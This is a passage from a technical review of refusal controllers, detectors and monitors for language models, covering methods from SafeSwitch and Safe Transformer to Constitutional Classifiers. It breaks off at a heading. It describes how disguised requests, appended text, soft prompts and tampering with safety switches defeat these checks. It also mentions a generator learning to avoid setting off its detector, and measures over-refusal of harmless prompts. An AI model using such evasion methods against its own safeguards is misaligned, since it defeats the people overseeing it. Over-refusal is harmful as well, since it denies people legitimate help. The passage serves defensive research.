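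The obvious remedy is to steer only when a detector finds harm. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes several such methods, including one that adjusts the steering strength to the request and one trained to leave harmless requests almost unchanged. Zhang and colleagues added checks to Gemma-2-9B that give an idea of how well such detection can work. They compared these checks with two separate guard models and with asking the model whether its own answer was harmful. The false alarms in the table are on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that contain alarming words.

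| Check | Harmful answers stopped after 500 tokens | False alarms on XSTest |
|---|---|---|
| Reinserted header | 79–94% | 6.2% |
| Probe at the header | 99.7–100% | 0.4% |
| Asking the model about its answer | 95–99% | 20.6% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 91–95% | 1.3% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 | 96–100% | 8.6% |

The probe did best on both measures, but its false alarms do not include the model's own refusals. Gemma-2-9B refused 14 per cent of the XSTest prompts even with no check added, and adding a precise detector does not reduce those refusals.

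The detectors also raised false alarms more often on ordinary test questions than on the alarming-sounding prompts in XSTest. The probe wrongly flagged 1.8 per cent of questions in a general reasoning test, more than four times its rate on XSTest. Llama Guard 4 wrongly flagged 13.2 per cent of questions in a general knowledge test, ten times its rate on XSTest. A developer who measured over-refusal only with suspicious-looking prompts would have missed these higher rates.

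## Controllers added to models that are already trained

A steering vector is only an actuator, so something else has to determine when to apply it. Several research groups have added both an actuator and a detector to models that were already safety-trained. This is much cheaper than training a new model, and it keeps the original model's refusals in place, so the controller only has to handle requests the model would wrongly answer.

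### Two probes and a refusal head

SafeSwitch multiplies its two probes' estimates, for harm and for compliance, and turns on the refusal head if the product is above 0.5. Readings of 0.9 and 0.4 give 0.36, so the head stays off. The first probe takes its reading at the last token of the prompt, and the second takes its reading after the model has written three trial tokens. When the head comes on, the program adds its weights, R, to the ordinary output head's table, W, before applying the table to the last activation, h:

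P(next token) = softmax((W + R)·h)

The published version, *SafeSwitch* (Han, Qian and colleagues, 2025), replaces W with the refusal head instead of adding to W. This is equivalent, because any replacement table equals W plus some change.

The probes take their readings at different points because the first few words of an answer help to show whether the model is complying, but they are not part of the request and made the first probe less accurate. Waiting for more than three tokens gained little.

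To train the probes, Han and colleagues needed harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, since otherwise the probes might only learn a style of writing. They had GPT-4o rewrite each harmful request to make its meaning harmless while keeping the sentence structure. For example, a request for household cleaners that could poison a neighbour's dog became a request for desserts to serve at a friend's party. The paired requests still differ in words like "poison", so a probe could tell them apart by detecting alarming words.

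The refusal head learned from refusals that GPT-4o had written, each with an explanation. This training changed less than 6 per cent of the model's weights. In Llama-3.1-8B, it also raised the share of refusals that gave a reason from 33 to 70 per cent.

### How well SafeSwitch works

Han and colleagues measured the probes with the F1 score, which combines the share of harmful answers the probes predict with the share of their predictions of harm that are correct. The score was above 90 per cent in the Llama model and above 87 per cent in all four models tested. SafeSwitch cut harmful answers by over 80 per cent according to the first version of the paper, and by about 80 per cent according to the published version.

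That figure covers two different results. On SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests in 45 categories, harmful answers fell by 85 to 91 per cent, depending on the model. On a second set, TrustLLM, they fell by 61 to 74 per cent. The probes were trained on SORRY-Bench requests, which may explain part of the gap. With a refusal head trained only on TrustLLM, the Llama model's rate of harmful answers on SORRY-Bench rose from 7 to 30 per cent. But the probes were still trained on SORRY-Bench, so this tested the actuator on unfamiliar requests, not the detector.

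About three quarters of the harmful answers that got past SafeSwitch did so because its probes left the refusal head off. With the head permanently on, the four models gave harmful answers to an average of about 2 per cent of SORRY-Bench requests, compared with 8.6 per cent when the probes controlled it.

With the head always on, the models answered only 2 to 41 per cent of the harmless but alarming-sounding prompts in XSTest, which would make them nearly useless for some purposes. When the probes controlled the head, the models answered 54 to 63 per cent, compared with 71 to 79 per cent before SafeSwitch was added. The probes wrongly flagged "How do I kill a mosquito in my room?", for example. They also wrongly flagged 9.7 per cent of the ordinary instructions in the Alpaca-eval test. At that rate, most alarms in normal use would be false, because harmful requests are rare.

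Han and colleagues also compared SafeSwitch with Circuit Breaker, a method that trains the model itself to disrupt its internal processing of harmful answers. After training on the same data, the Llama model with Circuit Breaker answered 25 per cent of SORRY-Bench requests, compared with 7 per cent with SafeSwitch, but was slightly better at following ordinary instructions. This is some evidence that an explicit detector helps, though it comes from one model.

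The hostile tests were broad, but they used only prompts that existed before SafeSwitch. SORRY-Bench includes 20 ways of disguising a request, such as role play or an appeal to authority. On four further sets of harmful requests, SafeSwitch lowered the Llama model's rate of harmful answers from between 4 and 13 per cent to between 0 and about 4 per cent. The researchers report no tests against an adversary who adapts to the probes or tries to remove them.

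### Harm that the probe loses sight of

An outside test was less favourable to the detector. In *Before the Last Token*, Doda (2026) tested the released first probe for the Llama model on harmful requests from SORRY-Bench. The probe caught 95.0 per cent of the requests in plain form, but 72.2 per cent when Doda surrounded them with misleading text from another collection. Similar probes that Doda trained for two other models caught 87 and 64 per cent of the disguised requests.

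The second probe cannot make up for these misses. No probability exceeds 1, so if the first probe gives less than 0.5, the product is also less than 0.5, however likely the model is to comply. The refusal head then stays off, which is a trigger failure. The model may still refuse without it, so these figures don't measure how many harmful answers would reach a user.

Lowering the threshold would catch more disguised requests, but the probe already flagged 23 per cent of the harmless XSTest prompts. Enlarging the probe did not reliably help either. When Doda made the middle layer of the probes 16 times as wide, the catch rate rose from 72 to 78 per cent in the Llama model and fell from 64 to 56 per cent in another.

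Doda then applied the Llama probe at every token of the prompts it had missed. A program could locate the original request within the surrounding text in 87 of these prompts, and the probe detected harm there in all 87. The signal had faded by the last token, where SafeSwitch takes its reading. Han and colleagues had themselves suspected that reading only one token might lose information.

A simple fix would be to raise the alarm if any token scores highly, but this flagged every harmless XSTest prompt along with every disguised harmful one. What worked better was to look at how the activations changed over the course of the request. Doda built one statistical model of these sequences for harmful prompts and another for harmless ones, then compared how well each fitted a new prompt:

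score = [log P(sequence | harmful) − log P(sequence | harmless)] / number of tokens

In the Llama model, the method caught 236 of the 250 disguised requests that the probe had missed, and it wrongly flagged only 9.5 per cent of the XSTest prompts. Since misses and false alarms both fell, the activations must contain information that the original probe was not using. Doda presents the method as a diagnosis rather than a finished defence. An adversary who knew about it could try to disguise the whole sequence, and nobody has tested whether that would work.

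Luo, Wei and Zhao, in *Detecting What Queries Seek*, also think that selective controllers intervene unreliably because of what their detectors read. They argue that the activations passed between layers mix too many kinds of information, and propose that detectors read the MLPs' outputs instead.

### A safety bit in the middle of the model

Feng, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Transformer*, built the detector and the actuator into the generator. They split a small Llama model with about 1 billion weights into a lower and an upper half and inserted a new module between them. An encoder in this module reads the whole prompt and gives it a score, z, which sets a single safety bit, s:

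s = 1 (answer) if z > 0

s = 0 (refuse) otherwise

An added attention block passes the bit to the upper layers, and the bit keeps the same value for the whole answer. An operator can read the model's judgment from the bit, or set the bit by hand.

The researchers trained the system in two stages. First, the encoder learned to classify 36,000 prompts, half of them ordinary instructions and half from a collection of prompts that had drawn unsafe responses. Then the upper layers learned to answer or refuse according to the bit. Their training data included each of 9,000 ordinary prompts twice, once with a helpful answer and the bit set to 1, and once with a refusal and the bit set to 0. Because the prompt was the same both times, the model could determine which response to give only from the bit.

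The meaning of a request must reach the upper layers by a route outside the module, although Feng and colleagues call the module an information bottleneck. Apart from the control bit, the module's bits take random values when the model is in use, so they cannot carry that meaning. They mainly affect wording. For example, a poem about spring comes out differently each time, while the answer to "What is the capital of France?" stays the same. The control bit works because training taught the upper layers to follow it, rather than because the module blocks other information from reaching them.

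### A good switch with poor judgement

The researchers tested the bit on the 250 harmless prompts in XSTest and on 200 harmful ones:

| Setting | Harmless prompts answered | Harmful prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 94.8% | 42.0% |
| Bit set by hand to "answer" | 95.2% | 39.0% |
| Bit set by hand to "refuse" | 0% | 100% |
| Model sets the bit itself | 32.8% | 99.5% |

The switch works almost perfectly. Setting it to "refuse" stops every answer, and setting it to "answer" makes the model behave almost as it did originally, including most of its original refusals. The problem is the judgement that sets the switch. When nobody overrides that judgement, the model refuses all but one of the harmful prompts but answers only about a third of the harmless ones. For example, it refuses to explain how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a computer program.

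The encoder had separated safe from unsafe prompts almost perfectly on test examples from the same sources as its training data. But those sources differ in style and subject as well as in harm, so the encoder could tell them apart without recognizing harm. XSTest is harder because its harmless prompts use the vocabulary of harmful ones.

On hostile prompts, the average rate of harmful answers fell from 24 to about 2 per cent across 12 combinations of question set and prompt style. This is less impressive because the model also refuses two thirds of harmless prompts that sound alarming, so it will naturally refuse most harmful ones too. Even so, it gave harmful answers to 19 to 20 per cent of the prompts in one combination, where extra text at the end disrupted the encoder. After ordinary finetuning on helpful answers, the same Llama model gave harmful answers to only 6 per cent. The paper's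 headline range of 0 to 0.7 per cent leaves out the 19 to 20 per cent result.

Even with the bit at "answer", when the module isn't restraining anything, the model's score on school mathematics problems fell from 36.1 to 24.0 per cent. Feng and colleagues point out that the training data contained no mathematics. However, ordinary finetuning on the same helpful answers lowered the score only to 33.6 per cent, so most of the loss probably comes from the module or from how the model was trained to use it. They tested only one small model, and more varied training data might improve both its judgement and its mathematics.

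Another limitation is that the bit cannot change if an answer turns harmful partway through. *Safety Alignment Can Be Not Superficial With Explicit Safety Signals* describes a method meant to avoid this by having the model use an internal safety signal throughout its response.

### Removing the controller or setting it the wrong way

Feng and colleagues object that SafeSwitch depends on an external probe, which someone could bypass or remove without changing the generator. They are right, because the ordinary output head is still in place and someone would only have to keep the program from switching away from it.

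Feng and colleagues' own design has much the same weakness, because anyone who can write to the safety bit can set it to "answer". The share of harmful XSTest prompts that the model refuses then drops from 99.5 to 39.0 per cent. They acknowledge this, but reply that changing the bit requires access to the model's internals, which someone who only types prompts does not have, and that a deployed system would need to restrict who can set it. That restriction would have to come from software outside the model, so the built-in controller would depend on an external safeguard.

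Building the controller into the model therefore adds little protection against someone who has the weights. Against someone who can only write prompts, the detector's quality matters much more than its location. Neither paper reports testing whether its controller survives further training of the generator, which could, for example, teach the upper layers of Safe Transformer to ignore the bit.

Disabling either controller does limited damage because it roughly restores the original model, whose own safety training still makes it refuse some harmful requests. Other switches can be more dangerous if misused. *Efficient Switchable Safety Control in LLMs via Magic-Token-Guided Co-Training* proposes training one model to behave in a lawful, an unfiltered or a refusing way, depending on which "magic token" appears in the system's instructions. Developers could use the unfiltered mode for internal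 testing. But if an outsider obtained its token and could place it in those instructions, the model might behave worse than if it had never had a switch.

### Rules as control tokens

*MOSAIC* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds control through the prompt. It represents each rule as a few control tokens placed before the user's text, and leaves all the model's weights unchanged. A control token takes up a place in the input as a word does, but its numerical values are learned in training and don't match any word a user could type. For a child's account, an operator might insert the tokens for alcohol and betting. The operator chooses which rules apply but relies on the model to recognize the requests that fall under them.

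The tokens learn to produce a refusal when a request breaks an active rule. For other requests, training penalises any difference between the model's word probabilities with and without the tokens:

penalty = KL(probabilities without tokens ‖ probabilities with tokens)

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. Training therefore adjusts the tokens to leave unrelated answers unchanged, down to the choice of words.

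Peng and colleagues tested this on five subjects that ordinary models will discuss but that might be unsuitable for children. With five control tokens per rule, Llama-3.1-8B refused 99.8 per cent of the requests it should have when one rule was active and 100 per cent when four were. It wrongly refused 4.3 per cent of other requests with one rule and 1.8 per cent with four. When they wrote the rules out in words instead, correct refusals fell from 76.7 per cent with one rule to 44.5 per cent with four. Vasileva found a similar decline when models had to follow many written instructions. Control tokens seem to avoid it, at least for a few rules.

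The tokens avoid this problem only if they are trained together. When the researchers trained each rule's tokens separately and then combined them, the model made about 50 per cent of the correct refusals with two rules and 33 per cent with three, roughly what one would expect if only one rule took effect each time. Five rules can form 31 combinations, so the researchers trained on a fixed number of examples for each size of combination. They could add a rule later without retraining the old tokens, and correct refusals stayed above 99 per cent.

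These results are good, but the task is easier than judging harm. A request about betting is usually recognisable by its topic, whereas a request about chemicals may be harmful or not depending on what the person wants. Peng and colleagues report no tests with disguised requests. The model processes text from left to right, so a user's words cannot change the activations of control tokens that come before them. They could still change how strongly the model attends to those tokens, and an attacker might exploit this.

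### Training the generator to work with controllers

SafeSwitch and MOSAIC leave the body of the generator unchanged, so it never learns to work with its controller. *Training Language Models to Cooperate with Inference-Time Controllers* (2026) tests whether such learning helps, but its controllers are programs that organise a model's reasoning, for example by having it criticise and revise a draft or by staging a debate. They don't restrain the model, and the experiments measured only how many mathematics problems it solved.

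Training a small Llama model with one of these programs could make it worse at working with another. With the program for criticising and revising drafts, the model solved 49.7 per cent of the problems before training and 44.0 per cent after training with a different program. After training with six programs, including that one for revising drafts, it solved between 61 and 66 per cent, depending on the training method.

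Some of this benefit carried over to new programs. With programs that rearranged familiar steps, the best of the four training methods produced a model that solved 70.7 per cent of the problems, compared with 68.3 per cent for the best model trained with a single program. With programs that used unfamiliar kinds of step, models trained with the four methods solved between 69.9 and 75.7 per cent, and a model trained with only the simplest program solved 74.9 per cent.

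If restraint works the same way, a generator trained with one safety controller might work less well with its replacement. That would make it harder to update the controller without retraining the generator, which is one of the main reasons for keeping the two separate. Training with several versions of a controller might help. But in these experiments, the controllers helped the model reach the answers that earned a reward, whereas a safety controller sometimes has to stop the model from completing a task. A generator rewarded only for completing tasks could learn to avoid setting off the detector.

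## Control channels and removable modules built in during training

Castillo and colleagues built a control signal into training from the start, because a generator that gets a controller only after training has already learned to predict text well without one. Their two MANCELLE models, with about 3 billion and 400 million weights, learn to rely on the signal while they learn to predict text.

### How the context sets a model's mode

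Training text comes from many sources with different habits, and an ordinary model has to infer from the text so far which kind it is continuing. Castillo and colleagues express this as

p(x | c) = Σ p(x | c, f) × p(f | c)

Here c is the context, x is the next token and f is the mode, such as "Wikipedia" or "Reddit". The sum runs over all modes. p(f | c) is the model's estimate of which mode it is in. This estimate depends only on the context, so whoever writes the context can change the estimate.

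Suppose the next word is an insult 1 per cent of the time in Wikipedia mode and 30 per cent of the time in Reddit mode. After an encyclopaedic opening, the model might give Reddit mode a probability of 5 per cent. The probability of an insult is then 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.30, or about 2.5 per cent. If a few added lines of forum chat raise the probability of Reddit mode to 90 per cent, the probability of an insult becomes 0.10 × 0.01 + 0.90 × 0.30, or about 27 per cent. But if the operator supplies "Wikipedia" through a separate input, the model no longer has to estimate the mode, and the probability of an insult stays near 1 per cent.

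The probability of an insult may not stay at exactly 1 per cent, because p(x | c, f) also depends on the context. Wikipedia articles sometimes quote insults, and a context that opens such an article makes an insult more likely even when the mode stays the same. Supplying the mode separately removes one way for text to influence the model, but not this one. The argument also assumes that the model will follow the supplied mode when the text suggests a different one. The model rarely learns this from ordinary documents, because their source and style usually agree.

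### A channel the generator can only read

MANCELLE has a generator, which processes text in the usual way, and a second stack of layers, the feature encoder, which processes only control signals. At every layer, the generator takes in information from the encoder through cross-attention, a form of attention that passes information from one sequence to another. This control channel runs only from the encoder to the generator, so the prompt cannot change how the encoder represents a signal.

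Two modes would be too few for practical use, so Castillo and colleagues took their signals from a sparse autoencoder with 65,536 features. After they discarded unclear features and grouped similar ones, the larger model had 844 control units, each with a short description. A signal can mark a unit as wanted or unwanted, or leave it out.

To teach the generator to use the channel, the researchers divided each training document into segments of about 256 tokens and worked out which units were active in each. The generator then had to predict a segment while receiving some of that segment's own units, which is like guessing the words of a paragraph after hearing what it is about. How much this can help is

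I(Y; F | C) = H(Y | C) − H(Y | C, F)

where H measures uncertainty, C is the context, Y is the next segment and F is its control signal. If the context already revealed everything in the signal, the difference would be zero and the generator would have no reason to read the channel. The researchers therefore made the context less informative. At 15 per cent of the boundaries between segments, they swapped in a continuation from another document. A text about volcanoes might turn into one about tax law, and only the control signal would indicate the change. These splices also give the generator practice at following the signal when the context points elsewhere.

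In ordinary use, nobody will set control units for every segment of every answer, so the model also learns to predict the next segment's units from the text so far and feeds these predictions into its own encoder. To get a particular behaviour, an operator blends a target setting with the predictions. The target can come from labelled examples or a one-sentence description.

Self-prediction partly undoes the separation. If the model predicts its control units from the text, whoever writes the text can influence them, and p(f | c) returns to the formula. Castillo and colleagues acknowledge that hostile text might manipulate the predictions, although they expect this to require access to the model's weights. An operator could avoid the problem by fixing the units' values, but the signal would no longer adapt as the answer develops.

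### Steering under hostile text

Castillo and colleagues tested the channel on concepts from AxBench, with a judge model scoring how strongly each answer expressed the concept. An adversary added text to the instructions to make the model drop the concept while still writing fluently. When the adversary searched for effective wording and saw only the model's replies, the larger MANCELLE model kept 92 per cent of its concept score with targets from examples and 88 per cent with targets from descriptions. Two stronger models received the concept in their prompts; Qwen2.5-3B kept 26 per cent of its score and SmolLM3-3B kept 19 per cent.

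This comparison overstates what the channel contributes, because MANCELLE was also trained on conversations with steered answers. A fairer comparison is with Pythia-2.8B, an ordinary model of similar size. After training on the same conversations with the concept stated in its prompt, it did nearly as well as MANCELLE against this adversary, keeping 85 per cent. A version that received a list of control units in its prompt kept 73 per cent.

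The channel made more difference against stronger adversaries. A separate model trained to write the hostile text defeated the steering for 21 of 47 concepts in the Pythia model with the concept in its prompt, but for only 2 of 37 in MANCELLE with targets from examples. The researchers also tried soft prompts, which are lists of numbers that need not correspond to words and that an adversary with the weights can optimise directly. Under these, MANCELLE kept 81 per cent of its concept score, while the two Pythia versions kept 33 to 42 per cent. However, MANCELLE's steering was incomplete after this attack, with scores of about 1 out of a possible 2.

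The best evidence for the channel itself comes from the smaller MANCELLE model. Castillo and colleagues compared it with an ordinary model of almost the same size (399 million weights against 412 million), trained on the same data with the same recipe. After attacks on the input, the MANCELLE model scored between 1.25 and 1.50, while the ordinary model scored at most 0.83 with its best steering method. A second ordinary model, which matched MANCELLE's generator but had no encoder, gave similar results. The channel therefore seems to provide a benefit that the data and the number of weights don't explain.

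### What the channel does not protect

The protection applies to attacks made through text. Someone who can write into the model's activations weakens MANCELLE's steering about as much as they weaken ordinary steering. The soft-prompt attack became far more effective, removing most of the steering, when the adversary could change a set of vectors that MANCELLE looks up for each input token and uses in 14 of its layers.

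MANCELLE is also somewhat less capable than comparable models. It scored 35.0 per cent on MMLU, a general knowledge test on which guessing gives 25 per cent, compared with 38.6 for Pythia and 57.0 for Qwen2.5-3B. Castillo and colleagues attribute the gap with Pythia to having repeated the same training data almost ten times. They repeated it because labelling enough new text with control units for a single pass would take about half as much computing as the training itself. A leading developer would have to do that labelling before knowing whether the method works in a much larger model.

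The tests also provide little evidence about refusal. In them, the model has to express a concept in every answer, whereas it should refuse only some requests. MANCELLE has no detector for harm, so something else would have to determine when to set the units that produce a refusal, and it could still miss a disguised request. Refusal also has to overcome a stronger tendency in the model than most AxBench concepts do, since those concepts only have to be worked into a harmless reply.

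### Marking which text is an instruction

MANCELLE requires training a model from scratch. Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, made a much smaller change that works on an existing model. ASIDE leaves the embeddings of instructions alone and rotates those of data by 90 degrees, taking the numbers in pairs:

(a, b) → (−b, a)

If the embedding of "ignore" were (3, 1) in an instruction, the same word in a web page would be rotated 90 degrees to (−1, 3). The software around the model decides which text is data, so imitating instruction markers in a web page doesn't change how its text is embedded. The model needs only ordinary finetuning on tasks that contain both instructions and data.

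Zverev and colleagues tested six models by placing an unrelated instruction either among the real instructions, where the model should obey it, or in the data, where it should not. ASIDE raised the models' scores on this test by 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points, with little loss of usefulness in most of them. It also reduced the average success rate of malicious instructions hidden in data, from 14.7 to 4.9 per cent on one test set and from 45.6 to 28.1 per cent on another. The benefit varied widely between models. On the second set, the success rate fell from 33 to 10 per cent in a Mistral model but only from 43 to 41 per cent in Llama 3.1 8B.

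The rotation itself seems to cause the improvement. When the researchers gave the hidden instruction an ordinary embedding and changed nothing else, the model obeyed it almost twice as often. But the models still obeyed some of the hidden instructions, even though a probe could tell instructions from data with 100 per cent accuracy from the first layer. A model can therefore encode the difference without acting on it, just as it can detect harm without refusing.

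The information also has to persist through the model's layers. An older method adds a learned offset to data embeddings instead of rotating them. It too separated instructions from data perfectly at first, but the separation faded in later layers, and on average the method gave almost no protection against hidden instructions.

ASIDE suits programs such as email clients, where the developer knows in advance that every email is data. It is harder to apply to a chatbot, because users often mix a request with the text they want it to work on. The experiments covered only single exchanges and started from models without safety training, so it is unclear how much the rotation would help a finished commercial model.

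### Anchoring the system prompt

Li (2026), in *System-Prompt Anchoring with Cross-Attention Layers*, gave an existing model a dedicated route to its system prompt, the developer's standing instructions. Li froze the model's weights and inserted a few new blocks, mostly in the later layers. In each block, every token from the user's message onwards can look up the whole system prompt and nothing else. To find out whether the route mattered, Li compared it with an addition of the same size, in the same places, that had no such route. The results for Llama-3.1-8B, in per cent, were mixed:

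| Test | Unmodified model | Added weights, no route | Added route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following explicit instructions (IFEval) | 71.2 | 61.7 | 69.1 |
| Following the system prompt over several turns (SysBench) | 60.8 | 42.3 | 58.6 |
| Attacks that succeed by giving many examples of bad behaviour | 10.0 | 38.1 | 25.0 |
| Attacks that succeed by hiding instructions in an agent's data | 82.0 | 71.6 | 81.9 |

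The route did better than the same-sized addition on the first three tests, but the unmodified model did better than either. The new blocks had no effect until training began, so training them on a narrow set of 50,000 examples probably caused the lower scores. Li's experiment is evidence that a route to the system prompt is a better use of extra weights than a general-purpose addition, but it gives developers little reason to add such a route to a model that already works. Li also warns that the route is "not a hard security boundary".

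As with MOSAIC's control tokens, later text cannot change the system prompt's activations but can draw the generator's attention away from them. This can still happen after Li's change because the generator still reads that text through its ordinary path. MANCELLE's generator also reads hostile text this way, but it was trained to use the control channel throughout pretraining, including on documents where the text conflicted with the channel. Li's generator was frozen and had no such training. This may be why MANCELLE's channel worked better, although the two designs have not been compared on the same tests.

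### Removing knowledge instead of restraining it

If developers can remove dangerous knowledge from a model, such as how to make a poison, they don't need a detector for it, and nobody who downloads the model can recover that knowledge by deleting a controller. Removal is difficult because the same weights hold dangerous and ordinary knowledge.

Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, addressed this by moving the dangerous knowledge into experts that they could then delete. They started with pretrained mixture-of-experts models. In each layer, they copied the eight experts that the model used most heavily for hazardous text compared with general text, and they weakened the originals. They then trained the model on both kinds of text, but let hazardous text update only the copies. The copies stayed off for general text, so the model relied on the original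 experts, which gradually lost hazardous knowledge because nothing reinforced it. Extra penalties trained the router to send hazardous text to the copies and general text elsewhere.

After deleting the new experts, Jin and colleagues applied an existing unlearning method to the rest of the model, which pushes the activations for hazardous text towards a random direction. In Qwen3.5, accuracy on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology fell from 83.2 to 32.4 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Putting the experts back raised it to 80.8 per cent. A developer could therefore serve the full version to approved researchers and publish the version without the experts.

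Deleting the experts accounts for less than half of that fall. On its own it lowered the score only to 62.9 per cent, while the clean-up without any new experts lowered it to 41.6. The benefit of moving the knowledge shows up mainly when the model goes through ordinary further training, on material that contains no life science:

| Version of Qwen3.5 | Hazardous biology score before further training | After |
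|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2% | 84.0% |
| Clean-up only | 41.6% | 78.8% |
| Experts deleted, clean-up, then further training | 32.4% | 63.0% |
| Same, but with the experts put back during training and deleted afterwards | 32.4% | 42.8% |

Clean-up alone evidently hid most of the knowledge without destroying it. When the experts were in place during training, much of what the model relearned apparently went into them and was removed when they were deleted. Jin and colleagues emphasise the 42.8 per cent, which is the right figure for a developer who finishes all training before release. But people who download the public version do not have the deleted experts, so if they train it further, the result may be closer to the third row. Someone who deliberately trained it on hazardous biology would presumably recover more.

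Removing experts has a drawback similar to over-refusal. Qwen3.5's MMLU score fell from 82.4 to 77.2 per cent. Across the three models that Jin and colleagues tested, ten biology and health subjects made up 15 per cent of the MMLU questions but accounted for 57 to 75 per cent of the loss, so a medical student would notice the difference. Deleting an expert affects everyone who uses that version of the model, whereas a controller can in principle judge each request.

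It may be easier to keep knowledge separate from the beginning. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, gave each layer one large shared MLP and a small extra module for each sensitive subject. During pretraining, training on virology papers always updated the virology module but updated the shared weights only about half the time. Deleting a module then gave nearly the same result as training a model without that subject, so one training run could produce five versions that would otherwise have needed five runs. This held for models with 50 million to 5 billion weights, and also after a small amount of further training intended to restore the missing subject.

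The modules had a clear advantage when half the training text had no labels. Roland and colleagues measured what a model still knew about a deleted subject by the share of normal training needed to reach the same level. With modules, this was 60 per cent on average. When they filtered out the labelled text instead of using modules, it was 85 per cent, because the unlabelled papers still taught the model the subject. They suggest that once a module specialises in virology, it absorbs most of what the model learns from similar papers, even unlabelled ones. Much of the 60 per cent reflects general skill with language, and the gap between removed and retained subjects widened as models grew. The researchers have not tested whether the separation survives the later training that turns such a model into an assistant.

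Removal works only for abilities that developers are willing to lose. An agent that pursues a forbidden goal may use only ordinary programming skill, which no developer would delete. The full version given to approved users would still need a controller, because it retains the dangerous knowledge.

### Can training make modules specialise?

Deleting a module is useful only if the targeted ability depends on it. In *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2025) tried to divide a model's abilities among modules the way the brain does. Their model, MiCRo, has four experts in every layer, one each for language, logic, social reasoning and general knowledge. They copied each layer of an existing model four times and trained the copies on 3,055 examples in which each sentence was labelled with the expert that should process it. Then they trained a router to choose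 the expert for each token. Finally, they trained the whole model on 939,000 ordinary examples without these labels, and the experts remained largely specialised.

EPFL, the Swiss university where much of the team works, illustrates the result with the example of splitting a dinner bill with a friend who has lost his job and is too proud to say so. The router sends the arithmetic to the logic expert and reasoning about the friend's feelings to the social expert.

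Switching experts off confirmed that the division affects what the model can do. Removing the logic expert sharply lowered scores on two mathematics tests, while removing the social expert raised them slightly. An operator can also change the style of an answer by leaving only one expert on. But the division is incomplete, since removing the language expert reduced performance on every test and some reasoning tasks used several experts at once.

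Large models do not seem to divide this neatly without such training. In *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026) examined Command A+, which has 218 billion weights. They used the router's choices to identify six groups of experts, for mathematics, code, general knowledge, Arabic, Chinese and Spanish, and predicted each group's function before switching any off. A group counted as a module if switching it off harmed performance on its own subject more than switching off random experts did, and harmed performance on any other subject at most a third as much. Only the Arabic group passed the strictest version of the test. Switching off the mathematics group also lowered scores on general reasoning, although the samples for that comparison were small.

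*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) reports more specialisation, but it is again clearest for language. Switching off the neurons that mattered for one language task lowered performance on other language tasks by 20.4 per cent and on tasks in other areas by less than 0.5 per cent. For physical reasoning, the effect within the area was only about four times the effect outside it.

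Salomone and colleagues suggest that Arabic separates easily because its script and vocabulary are distinctive, while mathematics and code share methods of reasoning. They did not test experts for safety, but judging harm seems closer to mathematics than to Arabic, because it depends on understanding what a request means and what someone could do with the answer. A module for judging harm would therefore probably share much of its machinery with the generator or need its own copy.

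MiCRo has no such module. Its logic expert corresponds to the multiple demand network, which some researchers link to executive control, but it solves problems and does not restrain the other experts. The router, as in other mixture-of-experts models, cannot stop an answer. To give MiCRo a controller, developers would have to add a part that can override all four experts and train that part on cases where the most likely answer is the wrong one to give.

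## Controllers and monitors in deployed systems

AI companies mostly add controllers around a finished generator, judging by what they have published. They combine text classifiers with probes on the model's activations. OpenAI has also built a central system for stopping its research models.

### A cheap check backed by a stronger one

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, a well-documented example, are trained to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic generates the training examples from a written set of rules, the "constitution". The first version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), had one classifier for the user's prompt and another for the model's answer. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 real conversations, and added 23.7 per cent to the cost of running the model.

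Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that people could get past this version, partly because some harmful answers look innocent unless read with the question. They replaced the pair with an "exchange classifier", which repeatedly checks the answer as it is generated, together with the conversation that led to it. This needed about 50 per cent more compute, so they looked for ways to use it less often.

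Cunningham and colleagues reduced the compute needed for screening by using two classifiers in a cascade. The first screens every exchange and passes anything suspicious to a stronger one, which makes the final decision. Suppose the first check uses 1 unit of compute and the second uses 3. Running the second check on 100 exchanges would use 300 units. Running the first on all 100 and the second on the 10 most suspicious would use 130. These are roughly the proportions in their system, where about 10 per cent of traffic went to the second stage.

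A false alarm at the first stage uses a little computing and does not inconvenience the user, so the first check can flag exchanges on much weaker evidence than a check that blocks answers by itself. It needs to be this sensitive because any harmful exchange it misses never reaches the second stage.

In the final version, the first stage is a probe that reads the generator's activations. The generator has already computed these, so the check needs almost no extra computation. Unlike the probes in SafeSwitch, this one cannot trigger a refusal by itself and can only trigger the second stage. The second stage combines a probe with a separate classifier that reads the text. The combination did better than either alone, which suggests that the two miss somewhat different things.

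The probe gives every token a score, and during training the researchers averaged the scores over the last M tokens:

averaged score = (score of this token + … + score of the token M − 1 places earlier) / M

Suppose M is 4 and the scores are −4, −4, 6 and −4. The third token alone would give a 99.8 per cent probability of harm, but the average is −1.5, which gives 18 per cent. Scores of 2, 3, 2 and 3 average 2.5, which gives 92 per cent. Averaging therefore trains the probe to respond to sustained evidence. This matters because Doda found that an alarm triggered by any high-scoring token flagged every harmless prompt in XSTest.

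Cunningham and colleagues ran the final system on Anthropic's real traffic in a shadow deployment, which recorded the classifiers' decisions without acting on them. The system flagged 0.05 per cent of the traffic and used one fortieth as much compute as the exchange classifier. If the 2025 figure for the original pair is a fair starting point, the final system adds about 1 per cent to the compute needed to run the model.

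The flag rate includes any correct alarms, so flagged harmless exchanges made up at most 0.05 per cent of traffic. At a flag rate of 0.05 per cent, a million exchanges would produce 500 flags. If 100 of the million were harmful and the system caught them all, it would flag four harmless exchanges for each harmful one, compared with about a hundred in the earlier example with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate. But a low average rate can still mean frequent interruptions for a few users. If biology and chemistry made up 1 per cent of exchanges and drew all the flags, the system would interrupt 5 per cent of those exchanges.

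### What the paid attackers found

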